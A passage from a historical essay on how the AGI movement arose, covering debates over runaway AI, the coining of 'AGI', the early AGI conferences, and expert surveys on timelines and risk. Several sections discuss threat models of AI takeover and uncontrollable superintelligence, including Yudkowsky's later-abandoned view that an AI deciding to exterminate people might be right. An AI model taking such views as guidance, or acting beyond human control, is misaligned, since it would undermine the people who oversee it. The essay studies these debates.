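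Joy's argument fits an engineered virus much better than a robot. A virus copies itself using its victim's cells, while a robot would need mines, chip plants and a power supply to do the same. Joy called the step from one intelligent robot to a robot species a small one, but did not explain how the robots would get these things. His case about AI therefore depends mainly on Kurzweil and Moravec. He also had no full answer to Vinge's objection that a ban would leave the technology to whoever ignored it. He agreed that an arms race would be very hard to stop once it began, and hoped that people would see less need for one in peacetime.

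Joy did not suffer for saying this. His *Technology and humanity reach crossroads* records that he had given a short version in October 1999, at the ceremony where the American Academy of Arts and Sciences admitted him as a member. But like Kurzweil, he did not depend on research grants.

### Impossible, or a long way off

In his answers to Hanson's commenters, Vinge recalled that people elsewhere usually objected that nobody could build a mind equal to a human one. Searle's point about consciousness matters as little to the danger as it did to Kurzweil's dates. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, made a more relevant argument, that human understanding involves something no computer can do. Vinge conceded that if the critics were right, there might never be a Singularity. But Penrose's argument applies only to computers, and two of Vinge's four routes began with human brains.

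Vinge himself suggested a better obstacle, that the usefulness of software might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same fixed amount of usefulness, so a thousandfold improvement would add only three times that amount. He did not claim this was true, but thought a long series of failed software projects would be a sign of it.

Computing experts were less dismissive than Vinge's usual audiences. He reported that in August 1992 the supercomputer company Thinking Machines had held a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". Most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away. Vinge learned this from private correspondence, but it suggests that people in the industry could discuss the goal among themselves without embarrassment.

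Hanson gave the most careful reasons for expecting slow change. He thought people who expected runaway growth were imagining an engineer who makes itself a little smarter, then uses the extra intelligence to make the next improvement faster. Suppose the first improvement takes a year and makes the engineer 10% more productive. If the next improvement is no harder, it takes about eleven months, the one after that about ten, and the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite after eleven years. But if each improvement is 10% harder than the last, every one takes a full year and there is no runaway growth. Hanson expected improvements to get harder because people make the easy ones first. He pointed out that computers had already made chip designers far more productive, yet chips were not improving any faster.

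In a separate essay, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson modelled the growth of the world economy and concluded that it might enter a much faster mode in about a century and a half. At the Stanford symposium of April 2000, where Joy also spoke, John Holland and John Koza gave more technical reasons to expect a delay. Arguments like these count heavily against Vinge's dates and his prediction of a runaway within days or weeks. They do little to weaken his claim that people could not control a superhuman machine, though a century would give people longer to work on the problem.

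### Society would adapt

Max More had no doubt that researchers would eventually build human-level AI, but he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses, for example, had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly rose. Anders Sandberg, another of Hanson's commenters, doubted that any one group could use a superintelligence to dominate the rest. He expected rivals to have prototypes of their own, just as other countries had acquired nuclear weapons after the United States did.

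Joy heard a simpler version from Danny Hillis, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, who told him over dinner that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis was responding to Kurzweil's prospect of people merging with robots. His answer does not apply to Moravec's prospect, in which humans would not survive.

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid made the fullest argument of this kind in 2000, in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. Brown, the chief scientist at Xerox, had worked on AI tutoring programs in the 1970s, and Duguid studied the social side of information technology. They accused Joy of looking at technology alone, when society and technology shape each other. Governments, markets and public opinion slow some inventions and redirect others, as protests had recently done with genetically modified food. They also thought nanotechnology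 and robots were much further from working than Joy supposed.

Brown and Duguid's argument is convincing for robots, which need investors, factories and buyers, but weaker for an engineered germ, which one person could release without selling it to anybody. The example of food supports their argument only in part. Joy noted that the public seemed to be turning against unlabelled modified food, but by then more than half of the world's soybeans already contained genes from other organisms. Institutions also don't always slow a technology down. Vinge expected dangerous machines because companies and armies compete, and Brown and Duguid's general point about society does not show that caution would win over that competition.

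Rodney Brooks gave a different reason not to fear a robot takeover in his 2002 book *Flesh and Machines*. He took the possibility of very capable robots seriously, but he thought people would put so much technology into their own bodies that they would always stay a step ahead of pure robots. His argument works only if engineers can improve people as fast as they improve machines. Surgeons have to work around a living brain, so they can't replace it the way a robot's designers can replace its entire processor.

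### Somebody else's subject

Joy complained that many people who knew about the dangers were "strangely silent". When he pressed them, they told him that universities were full of bioethicists who studied such things, and that experts had already written about it all. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply on the Extropians' website, similarly but publicly accused Joy of ignoring earlier work in a way that no scientist's peers would accept. It also called relinquishment unrealistic.

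Joy admitted that he had come late to the subject. But an old argument can still be right, and bioethicists were unlikely to know whether a machine would keep following a rule built into it. Joy complained that people stayed silent but did not say whether any of them worked in AI, so his complaint is not evidence that AI researchers in particular were afraid to speak.

### Who debated the danger

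Several of Hanson's commenters accepted that superhuman machines were coming but disagreed about what the machines would do. Nielsen doubted that the machines would want to rule, remarking that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. He added that humans and bacteria both flourish because they mostly want different things.

Bostrom thought a superintelligence would keep whatever values its makers gave it, sensible or not. He could imagine one whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He did not expect this, because he saw no reason for anyone to build such a machine on purpose, and giving it those values by accident would take a serious mistake. This is an answer to Vinge's claim that a superintelligence could not be a tool, but it means the outcome depends on the makers getting the values right the first time.

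Yudkowsky took the opposite view. He thought imposing fixed goals on an AI was extremely dangerous, because the machine might come to interpret words such as "serve" and "humans" in ways its makers never intended. He preferred to let the AI work out for itself what was good. If it then decided to exterminate people, he wrote, its reasons would be so compelling that people would agree with them if they were intelligent enough. He later abandoned this position and became one of the best-known people warning about such machines.

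Vinge told Hanson's commenters that he hoped for a slow transition, which would be much safer. He most feared a sudden transition during an arms race between two countries, each convinced that the first to build a superhuman machine would win for good. They would spy on each other with better and better technology and take bigger risks as the final hours approached.

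## How the goal returned under the name AGI, 2002 to 2008

In 1997, a year before Vinge described that arms race to Hanson's commenters, Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote about a similar one in a conference paper. *Nanotechnology and International Security* contains the earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. They did not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they could run a mine, fly an aeroplane or plan a battle.

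Gubrud argued that people had slowed the Cold War arms race because they get tired, make mistakes, go home to rest and resist being herded into senseless wars. A country that replaced them with machines would lose this restraint, and a factory that ran itself could also build more factories. He thought that molecular machines might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes, doubling their number each time. A country that started an hour late would then be four doublings behind and outnumbered 16 to 1, so both sides would want to start first. Gubrud wanted treaties and inspections in place before any such race began.

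AI researchers were unlikely to come across the paper, because the conference was about nanotechnology and Gubrud's abstract describes his contribution as a poster. He also used the phrase without noting that it was new. The people who made the phrase the name of a field learned of his paper only years later.

### A title for a book

In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin, a software developer, were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at or above the human level. Their provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, presumably because it implied that everyone else's AI was not real. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love the phrase but liked it better than the alternatives.

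One alternative was "strong AI", which Ray Kurzweil was using for roughly the same thing. Goertzel and Pennachin objected that it implied other AI was weak, and they thought it needlessly insulting to call a program like Deep Blue weak. They also objected that philosophers already used "strong AI" in John Searle's sense, for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Legg's phrase kept the familiar "AI" and recalled the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel admitted that it had faults too, since no real system is completely general and nobody is quite sure what intelligence is.

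The editors were therefore trying to avoid giving offence, much like the people who had called their programs "knowledge-based systems" twenty years earlier. But the editors stated their ambition with the word "general", whereas the older name played down the programs' resemblance to a mind.

Pei Wang of Temple University, one of the book's contributors, thought AGI was simply AI as its founders had meant it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2006 paper for an AAAI symposium, he wrote that the field was not what it should be and ought to turn to general-purpose systems. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, the outline for a talk he gave in Shanghai the following year, he wrote that AI and AGI "were originally the same, but currently different". This history was less polite than the name AGI, because it implied, as "Real AI" had, that most of his colleagues had kept the name of the field and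 abandoned its subject.

### What the publications show about dates

Goertzel remembers *Artificial General Intelligence*, his book with Pennachin, coming out in 2005. According to the publisher, Springer, the hardback appeared on 30 November 2006, with a copyright date of 2007. Most of the chapters had been ready since 2002 and 2003. Goertzel also places the second AGI conference in 2010, but according to *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2009), it was held in Arlington, Virginia, in March 2009.

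No publication establishes when Legg suggested the name AGI. Goertzel says "2002 or so", and Wang says that work on the collection began in 2001. The usual date of 2002 is therefore based on memory, although an email from the time may still exist.

Because of the delay, few people outside the editors' circle can have come across the term before 2006. By then Andrew Ng's workshop on human-level AI had already taken place.

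According to Springer's description, the editors "christen" a body of research that had kept a low profile and is set apart by its explicit focus on engineering general intelligence "in the short term". This definition was risky because it combined the goal with a schedule. Researchers who shared the goal but refused to predict a date, as John McCarthy did, could reject the label for that reason alone.

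### The workshop in Bethesda

The group first met under the new name on 20 and 21 May 2006 in North Bethesda, Maryland, six months before the book appeared. The Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute hosted the meeting, and about 40 people attended, according to Wang. KurzweilAI's *PowerPoints for First Artificial General Intelligence workshop available* (2006) names speakers from IBM and several universities, and quotes the institute as saying that AI was "poised to make a transition" from narrow problem-solving to human-level intelligence.

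In *Panel Discussion*, Franklin, de Garis and colleagues (2006) discussed what the bottlenecks to AGI were and how soon it would arrive. A cautious academic would have avoided the question of timing. *seminal singularity and agi events* (2006), a blog post from the same month, complained that people in the field were working almost entirely alone, without a common vocabulary, and that theorists were biased against action.

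The proceedings addressed some of these problems. IOS Press published the proceedings in 2007, according to dblp's *AGI 2006*, although some catalogues give the year of the meeting. One chapter compares four designs for a general machine. In another, Legg and Marcus Hutter collect more than 70 definitions of intelligence, by Goertzel's count.

Wang and Goertzel answered eight objections in their introduction. Critics said that AGI was impossible, that general intelligence did not exist, that special-purpose systems worked better, that AI already included AGI, that it was too early for AGI, that AGI was hype, that the research was fruitless, and that it was dangerous. Some argued that no system can solve every problem. Wang and Goertzel replied that they meant only a system with the potential to solve any problem, given the right experience.

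Advocates drew up this list, so they may have left out objections they could not answer, but it is still useful evidence of what they expected to hear in 2007. A colleague could raise most of the eight objections out of disbelief, without despising anyone. "Hype" comes closest to stigma because calling the work hype means doubting the researchers' honesty as well as their theories.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

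A formal definition was one way to answer the charge of hype. In 2007 Legg and Hutter published such a definition in the journal *Minds and Machines*, the measure that Legg also set out in his thesis. They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. The measure is a sum over all computable environments:

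intelligence of an agent = sum of 2^(-K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Suppose there are only two environments, and in both the agent repeatedly chooses between two buttons. In the first, the left button always gives a reward. In the second, the rewarded button follows a repeating pattern in which left and right are rewarded equally often. Suppose K is 3 bits for the first and 5 bits for the second (real programs would be longer), so the weights are 1/8 and 1/32. One agent always presses left. The other experiments and looks for patterns, so it misses some reward at the start.

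| | Left always pays (weight 1/8) | Repeating pattern (weight 1/32) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.141 |
| Looks for patterns | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.125 |

The agent that always presses left wins, although the other has the higher plain average. If we add a third environment, also 3 bits long, in which the right button always gives a reward, the first agent gets nothing there and stays at 0.141, while the second gets 0.8 again and rises to 0.225. The formula therefore rewards generality. A specialist can win when there are few environments, but it falls behind as the sum includes more.

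Nobody can use it as a test, because K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, cannot be computed. Anyone can write such a program and count its bits, but proving that it is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can determine which ones. The value of K also depends somewhat on the programming language.

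The measure gave the group something it could defend in a peer-reviewed journal, but it did little to help anyone trying to build a machine. In a talk published in early 2007, Goertzel complained of "distressingly little research", even among AGI researchers, on systems that could reflect on themselves and learn creatively. He thought such systems were harder to build than narrow AI and harder to analyse than completely general systems, which exist only in theory.

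### Memphis, March 2008

In April 2007, the organisers announced a larger and more formal meeting and advertised it to two very different audiences. Williams (2007) sent the call for papers, *CFP*, to a mailing list for specialists in knowledge representation, a well-established branch of AI. It tactfully described narrow systems as steps towards thinking machines. At about the same time, Goertzel (2007) posted *ANNOUNCEMENT* to SL4, a mailing list for people interested in the Singularity, saying that the conference would be mainly technical but that non-academics were welcome.

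The First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, or AGI-08, took place at the University of Memphis from 1 to 3 March 2008, "in cooperation with AAAI". That phrase was probably worth more to the group than a date close to an AAAI conference would have been. Neither of the first two AGI meetings had such a date, because the AAAI held its 2006 and 2008 conferences in July. The first meeting, the Bethesda workshop, came a week after the Singularity Summit at Stanford.

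*taking ai to next level* (2008), a blog post, reproduces the publicity, in which the organisers promised 100 researchers, "mostly PhD scientists". They evidently expected people to doubt the speakers' qualifications. IOS Press published the papers as *Artificial General Intelligence 2008* (2008), edited by Wang, Goertzel and Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis. In their preface, the editors thank 28 referees by name, among them Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, an examiner of Legg's thesis.

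At least seven of the referees also had papers in the volume. This happens at many small conferences, but it means the reviews mainly reflect what other AGI researchers thought of the work. The conference was also fairly easy to get into, at least by the following year, when it received 67 submissions, accepted 33 as full papers and included 13 more as position papers.

Several speakers had solid academic reputations. According to the AGI-08 programme, John Laird described extensions to Soar. The philosopher John Pollock presented OSCAR, a program that drew tentative conclusions of the kind McCarthy wanted. The roboticist Ronald Arkin spoke about keeping armed robots within the laws of war. Brian Milch argued that the most feasible way to give a machine enough knowledge of the world was to let it learn from online text, images and video. Developers of language models later used a similar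 approach, though not with the probability models he proposed.

Other contributions were much easier to mock. Hugo de Garis reported a four-year grant of 3 million yuan to build "China's first artificial brain" from about 15,000 small neural networks, with a robot body that cost $1,000. One session was called "Catalyzing the Coming AGI Renaissance".

The organisers put most of the futurism into a separate workshop after the main conference. According to the list of AGI-08 papers, de Garis presented "The Artilect War" there, another speaker discussed how to engineer utopia, and Stephen Omohundro gave a paper on the drives that capable machines would tend to have and what might go wrong as a result. The AGI-08 workshop page gives a scientific reason for holding the workshop, which is that earlier discussions of these subjects had not always taken account of the technical work. The separation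 also let the editors present the main programme as ordinary research.

### Who stayed away

Nilsson, McCarthy, Minsky and Brachman had all publicly urged the field to return to human-level AI, but none of them appears on the programme as an author, panellist or session chair. Nor do Stuart Russell, Yann LeCun and the other well-known researchers whom Ng and his fellow organisers had invited in 2005. Some of them may have been in the audience, and nobody is known to have refused an invitation.

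Senior researchers could discuss the goal without travelling to Memphis. Notes from the AAAI (2006) Fellows' Symposium, a gathering of the society's most distinguished members, record a session by Russell called "Can We Design an Architecture for Human-Level Intelligence?" The senior researchers' absence from Memphis may reflect a low opinion of the AGI group, but it doesn't show that they thought its goal ridiculous.

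Mainstream researchers published few judgments of the first meetings. The AAAI let the group use its name in 2008, which suggests that its officers did not find the group disreputable. The current version of Wang's *Artificial General Intelligence* says that mainstream AI did not widely accept the group's perspective, and that the researchers therefore started their own conferences in 2008 and a journal in 2009. *Forget AI, All The Cool Kids Work on AGI Now* compares the 100 people at the second AGI conference with the 1,000 at the AAAI's meeting in 2008. These figures are consistent with Wang's account, but a new specialist conference would usually be smaller than its parent society's, whatever people thought of its subject.

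### A refuge or a target

People already committed to the goal could now find each other by searching for the new name, and students could cite a shared literature instead of defending the whole idea in every paper. Their meetings grew from about 40 people in 2006 to more than 200 at the fourth conference in 2011. The Foresight Institute's *Report on Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence published* quotes Goertzel as saying that the conference had less of a "wild-eyed maverick feel" and felt more like normal science. He was praising a conference he had helped organise, but he also conceded that the earlier ones had felt different.

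It is harder to credit the name with making the subject respectable elsewhere. Wang writes that "human-level AI" and similar topics became "less taboo (though still far from popular)" after calls for general-purpose systems returned between 2004 and 2007. His outline of June 2007 doesn't include that phrase, so he probably made the judgment later. The most respectable meetings of those years, including Ng's workshop and the one the National Science Foundation paid for in 2007, used the term "human-level" AI instead. Attitudes had begun to soften before the book appeared, among people who did not need its title to discuss the subject.

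Some of the remaining stigma probably also attached to the name. Anyone who disliked short-term promises, artificial brains or talk of utopia could now associate all three with "AGI". Mainstream researchers could keep the goal while rejecting the label, and even Legg remembered avoiding it in his thesis. One could test the label's effect by sending referees the same paper with "AGI" in the title of some copies and "human-level AI" in others. Without such a test, it seems likely that the name helped insiders more than it changed outsiders' minds before 2009.

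Some of the group's work did reach the mainstream. In spring 2012 the AAAI's own magazine published *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, a roadmap by Adams, Arel and colleagues based on a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. They wanted tasks that would let rival groups compare general systems, as DARPA's contests had done for narrow ones. They thought a detailed measure of general intelligence was practically impossible, so for the time being they adopted the goal behind Nilsson's employment test.

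Adams and colleagues listed eight features that test environments and tasks should have, such as novelty and the presence of other agents. They also listed twelve requirements for the systems, the first of which was that a system should handle new tasks without reprogramming. IBM's quiz-playing system Watson failed this requirement because moving it to insurance or call-centre work would have taken significant reprogramming.

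Ten years after the name AGI was coined, they still could not draw an ordinary roadmap because they had neither a well-defined starting point nor an agreed destination. They settled on a child's development from birth to adulthood as their framework and placed seven test scenarios along it, without specifying routes between them.

Later critics made this vagueness their main complaint. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 position paper by Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues at a leading machine-learning conference, argues that the term's popularity gives a false impression that researchers agree on a goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think a vague goal leads to bad experiments, because almost any result can count as progress towards it. They also criticise definitions based on economic value, such as OpenAI's standard of outperforming people at most economically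 valuable work. Nilsson's employment test is open to much the same objection, since it leaves out unpaid work such as raising one's own children.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's measure as an example of a definition that looks purely technical but contains hidden value judgments. The measure gives a button puzzle more weight than the care of a sick patient, for example, because a shorter program can describe the puzzle. That is a choice about what matters, and no theorem can justify it. Legg and Hutter could reply that any single score needs some weighting and that they had at least stated theirs.

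These critics object to treating human-level AI as the field's single guiding goal, but they do not call it impossible or ridicule people who want it. They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals by many methods, and they cite the long neglect of deep learning as a warning against sidelining unpopular research for bad reasons. AGI researchers could have made the same argument in 2008, when narrow tasks dominated the field and they wanted more acceptance for their own work.

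## What the polls at AI@50 and AGI-09 showed

Two months after the AGI workshop in Bethesda, Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the summer project that gave AI its name. The organisers had the audience vote on when machines would match human intelligence. In March 2009 three researchers put similar questions to attendees at the second AGI conference, AGI-09. Polls like these can help distinguish fear of speaking from disbelief in human-level AI, because researchers who are afraid to speak should give more hopeful answers in a secret vote than in public.

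### The vote at Dartmouth

AI@50 ran from 13 to 15 July 2006. DARPA contributed $200,000, and most of the programme was about the future, according to *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs*, an article in the student newspaper The Dartmouth. Five of the men who had attended the 1956 conference came back. The audience also included other prominent AI researchers, a few theorists, and several dozen graduate students and postdoctoral researchers whom DARPA had sponsored.

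Over the three days, people used wireless devices to answer 39 multiple-choice questions. The organisers never formally published the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them and printed a selection in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). One question was when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence".

| Answer | Votes | Share |
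|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

Of the 123 voters at AI@50, 100 thought machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence or would never do it. The question asked for the earliest date, so these answers are more pessimistic than they look. Its wording closely follows the 1955 proposal, so the 50 people who chose "never" apparently rejected the founding conjecture of the project they had come to celebrate. Some of them may have thought such a machine possible in principle and doubted only that anyone would ever build it.

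The poll has several defects. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* calls it seemingly informal and lists the number of voters as unknown, though the organisers' counts have since supplied that number. It also cites Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, who said that many of the voters were probably students and that some people may have thought "every aspect of human intelligence" included consciousness.

The presence of students matters more for the accuracy of the forecast than for the question of stigma. Junior researchers had the most to lose by speaking openly, so their votes would be useful to know, but nobody has published them separately.

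Another question from the same day gives some support to the doubt about wording. It asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, and only 15 of 110 voters said never. If the same people voted on both questions, at most 13 skipped this one. In that case, at least 22 of the 50 who had said that machines would never simulate every aspect of intelligence must have expected people to learn enough to simulate thought. They may have believed that machines could reason but not feel or be aware, or that people would have the knowledge and not use it. Either way, many of those who voted "never" probably did not mean that a machine could never do most human intellectual work.

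### What the speakers predicted

The veterans of 1956 also made predictions to the audience. John McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely, but not assured, by 2056, a bolder position than in his papers, where he declined to give a date. Oliver Selfridge, a pioneer of machine perception, expected computers in 2056 to plan more and have something like feelings, but to fall short of human level. Trenchard More thought it very unlikely that machines would ever match human imagination, and hoped that people would always dominate them.

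Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction underlies AIXI, said really smart machines were not far off. He thought the danger was political, because such technology gives individuals and governments a great deal of power they could misuse. He told The Dartmouth that he often thought about technology making weapons easier to produce, but he hoped people would manage these dangers and use AI to help cure diseases such as cancer.

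Marvin Minsky said that to make progress, he wanted a few bright researchers to pursue their own good ideas instead of repeating their advisers' work, and he complained that too many students were going into business or law. Ray Kurzweil, who had not been at the original project, said people could be confident that a machine would pass the Turing test within 25 years, but many in the audience disagreed.

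Three of these six speakers, McCarthy, Solomonoff and Kurzweil, leaned towards expecting something close to human-level AI within fifty years, compared with 19% of the voters. If researchers had been hiding widespread optimism out of fear, the voters should have been more optimistic than the speakers. But six speakers are a very small group, and all of them were too famous or too independent to worry much about ridicule.

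### Twenty-one people in Arlington

Ben Goertzel, his sociologist father Ted and Seth Baum surveyed 21 of the about 100 people at AGI-09 in Arlington. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) summarised the results for the futurist magazine h+, and *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) gave the full account in a forecasting journal. Just over half of the respondents were academics. Most of the others worked for companies or independent research groups, and one was a software patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

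Respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (aged eight or nine), doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpassing human intelligence. For each, they gave a best estimate and the dates by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance. The median date for an even chance was 2030 for the third-grade milestone, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. For the Turing test, the median dates for a 10% and a 90% chance were 2020 and 2075, according to AI Impacts.

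All the respondents agreed that superhuman intelligence would not arrive before the other milestones, but disagreed about the order of the rest. One objected, as Hayes and Ford had, that the Turing test requires a machine to hide its abilities, and thought Nobel-quality science would be easier. Another thought a program might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing without being as intelligent as a child. Some asked which version of the Turing test the survey meant. The researchers told them to assume a one-hour conversation, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute test through tricks. GPT-4.5's success in a five-minute test therefore does not meet their milestone.

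Opinion on superhuman intelligence was especially divided. Five of the 21 expected it within 20 years, according to a summary that the Slashdot user destinyland posted in *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Elhefnawy (2010) noted from the published chart that others said it would never come.

Five of the 21 AGI researchers, or 24%, expected superhuman AI within 20 years, but the sample is too small to support so exact a figure. If the 21 had been a random sample from a large group, the 95% interval for the share of the whole group would run from about 11% to 45%. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true share in about 95% of samples.) For the 41% of the 123 votes at Dartmouth that were "never", the same calculation gives a range of about 32% to 49%. These intervals account only for chance in sampling, not for how either group came together,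 and neither was a random sample of AI researchers.

### Money and harm

The AGI-09 survey also asked what would happen if funders spent $100 billion a year on AGI, although a typing error sometimes changed the figure to $1 billion. Most respondents changed their predicted dates by only a few years. They wanted new theory from a few capable people, and several thought so much money would slow research by turning scholars into administrators. One feared that it would make a field corrupt and hostile to dissent. Goertzel and colleagues considered these doubts very likely sincere, since the respondents would have been the first to benefit from the money. The inference is reasonable, although people outside the established institutions might also expect a huge programme to fund their rivals.

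The survey's respondents estimated the chance of a bad outcome for humanity if the first AGI able to pass the Turing test were created by an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four of the 21 put the chance above 60% in all three cases. Only four gave the same estimate for each creator, so most thought it mattered who built the machine. Some worried mainly about the AGI itself, and others about the people who would control it.

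Many of these people were trying to build AGI, and some thought it would probably turn out badly. They evidently weren't embarrassed to discuss the danger, at least among themselves. One respondent predicted that in thirty years computers would do almost all the intellectual work of doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers for pennies an hour.

### Two audiences at opposite ends

AI Impacts judges the AGI-09 respondents to be highly selected for optimism, because people are more likely to attend a conference on building general intelligence if they think someone can build it. The Dartmouth audience leaned toward pessimism. Goertzel and colleagues describe its voters as handpicked academics, most of whom did not work on AGI, and people who think the general goal is hopeless will naturally work on something narrower.

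By Elhefnawy's count, 15 of the 21 people polled at AGI-09 (71%) expected a machine to pass the Turing test by the 2040s. At AI@50, only 23 of 123 (19%) expected a full simulation of human intelligence by 2056. The gap is too wide to be luck, even with samples this small. Part of it comes from the difference between the questions, because a machine could pass a Turing test without simulating every aspect of intelligence. The rest probably comes from who attended each conference. Opinion in the field as a whole presumably lay between the two results.

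Goertzel and colleagues nevertheless wrote that their results broadly agreed with the Dartmouth poll and with a 2007 online survey, in which most of 888 respondents expected human-level AI within half a century. They concluded that belief in human-level AI "just around the corner" was no longer on the fringe. The Dartmouth votes are weak evidence for this, since only 7% of voters chose a date within 25 years. But 19% chose a date within fifty years, which is a substantial minority at a conference of mainstream researchers, and few people would have guessed it from the field's journals.

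The forecasts still attracted scorn outside the conferences. When Slashdot discussed the AGI-09 survey in 2010, one reader blamed AI's reputation for failure on "a fringe few" who kept claiming that humanlike robots were five or ten years away, and wrote that such predictions "hurt the field so much". Nobody knows whether he worked in AI, but the norm of modesty rests on the same reasoning. His complaint did not fit the survey, whose median respondent put an even chance of AI passing the Turing test about thirty years away.

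### Michie's poll of 1972

An older poll, from 1972, gives some idea of what researchers expected before the AI winter. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence estimated how long it would take for computers to show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Donald Michie reported their answers in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Nature, 1973), though it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*.

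The respondents chose among five answers. Nobody picked 5 years, 1 picked 10, 17 picked 20, 19 picked 50 and 25 picked more than 50. Müller and Bostrom print these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* counts 63 respondents, which is close to that total. If so, about 60% of them expected human-level AI by 2022, three times the share at Dartmouth who expected it within fifty years.

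The comparison is rough because Michie's table shows no "never" answer and "adult human level" is an easier standard than every aspect of intelligence. Still, such a large fall suggests that decades of disappointment had changed what researchers believed as well as what they were willing to say. Most of the experts in the poll were also less rash than Herbert Simon, since they chose 50 years or more.

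They also rated the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. In 1972, then, a researcher could poll computer scientists about a machine takeover and publish the results in a leading scientific journal.

### Anonymous surveys after 2010

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups and promised to keep the answers anonymous. They asked when machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a standard close to Nils Nilsson's employment test. They also asked how such machines would affect humanity in the long run.

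| Group | Replies | Median year for an even chance | Average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |

The most-cited authors gave a date only ten years later than the AGI enthusiasts did, and just 4% of all respondents said there would never be an even chance. The gap between the Dartmouth and Arlington polls was much wider. The easier standard probably accounts for much of the change, but low response rates may account for some, since people who think the idea is confused are less likely to answer a questionnaire about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire".

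To check for this bias, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, and only three then answered. Their dates were not consistently later than everyone else's, but three answers are far too few to show whether the bias exists. The overall median of 2040 deserves particular caution, because people from the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies.

Müller and Bostrom invented the term "high-level machine intelligence" for their survey because they thought "human-level intelligence" provoked resistance, and because "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence" would tie the survey to particular groups. They had not measured this resistance, but they needed replies from mainstream researchers in 2012 and thought they would get fewer if they used the usual names for the subject.

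Later surveys reached more of the mainstream. In March 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked 193 Fellows of the AAAI, senior members of the field, when machines would surpass human intellect in practically every field. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*, 80 replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. The share answering "never" was well below the 41% at Dartmouth, even though Etzioni's standard was at least as hard to meet.

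The same year, Katja Grace and her colleagues invited 1,634 researchers from major AI conferences to answer a longer survey, and 352 did. The blog Slate Star Codex preferred this sample to Müller and Bostrom's because it did not draw heavily on "experts at weird futurist conferences". A much larger survey followed in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the forecasts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. It also reports tests of whether some groups had been more likely than others to respond.

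The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The previous survey, in 2022, had put this date at 2060, according to AI Impacts. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and a shift of 13 years in little more than a year suggests that researchers' forecasts respond strongly to recent results. The wording of the question had an even larger effect. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could fully automate all human occupations, the date for an even chance was 2116, although a machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job. This 69-year difference within one survey is a reason not to read too much into the exact figures from Dartmouth.

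### Fear or disbelief

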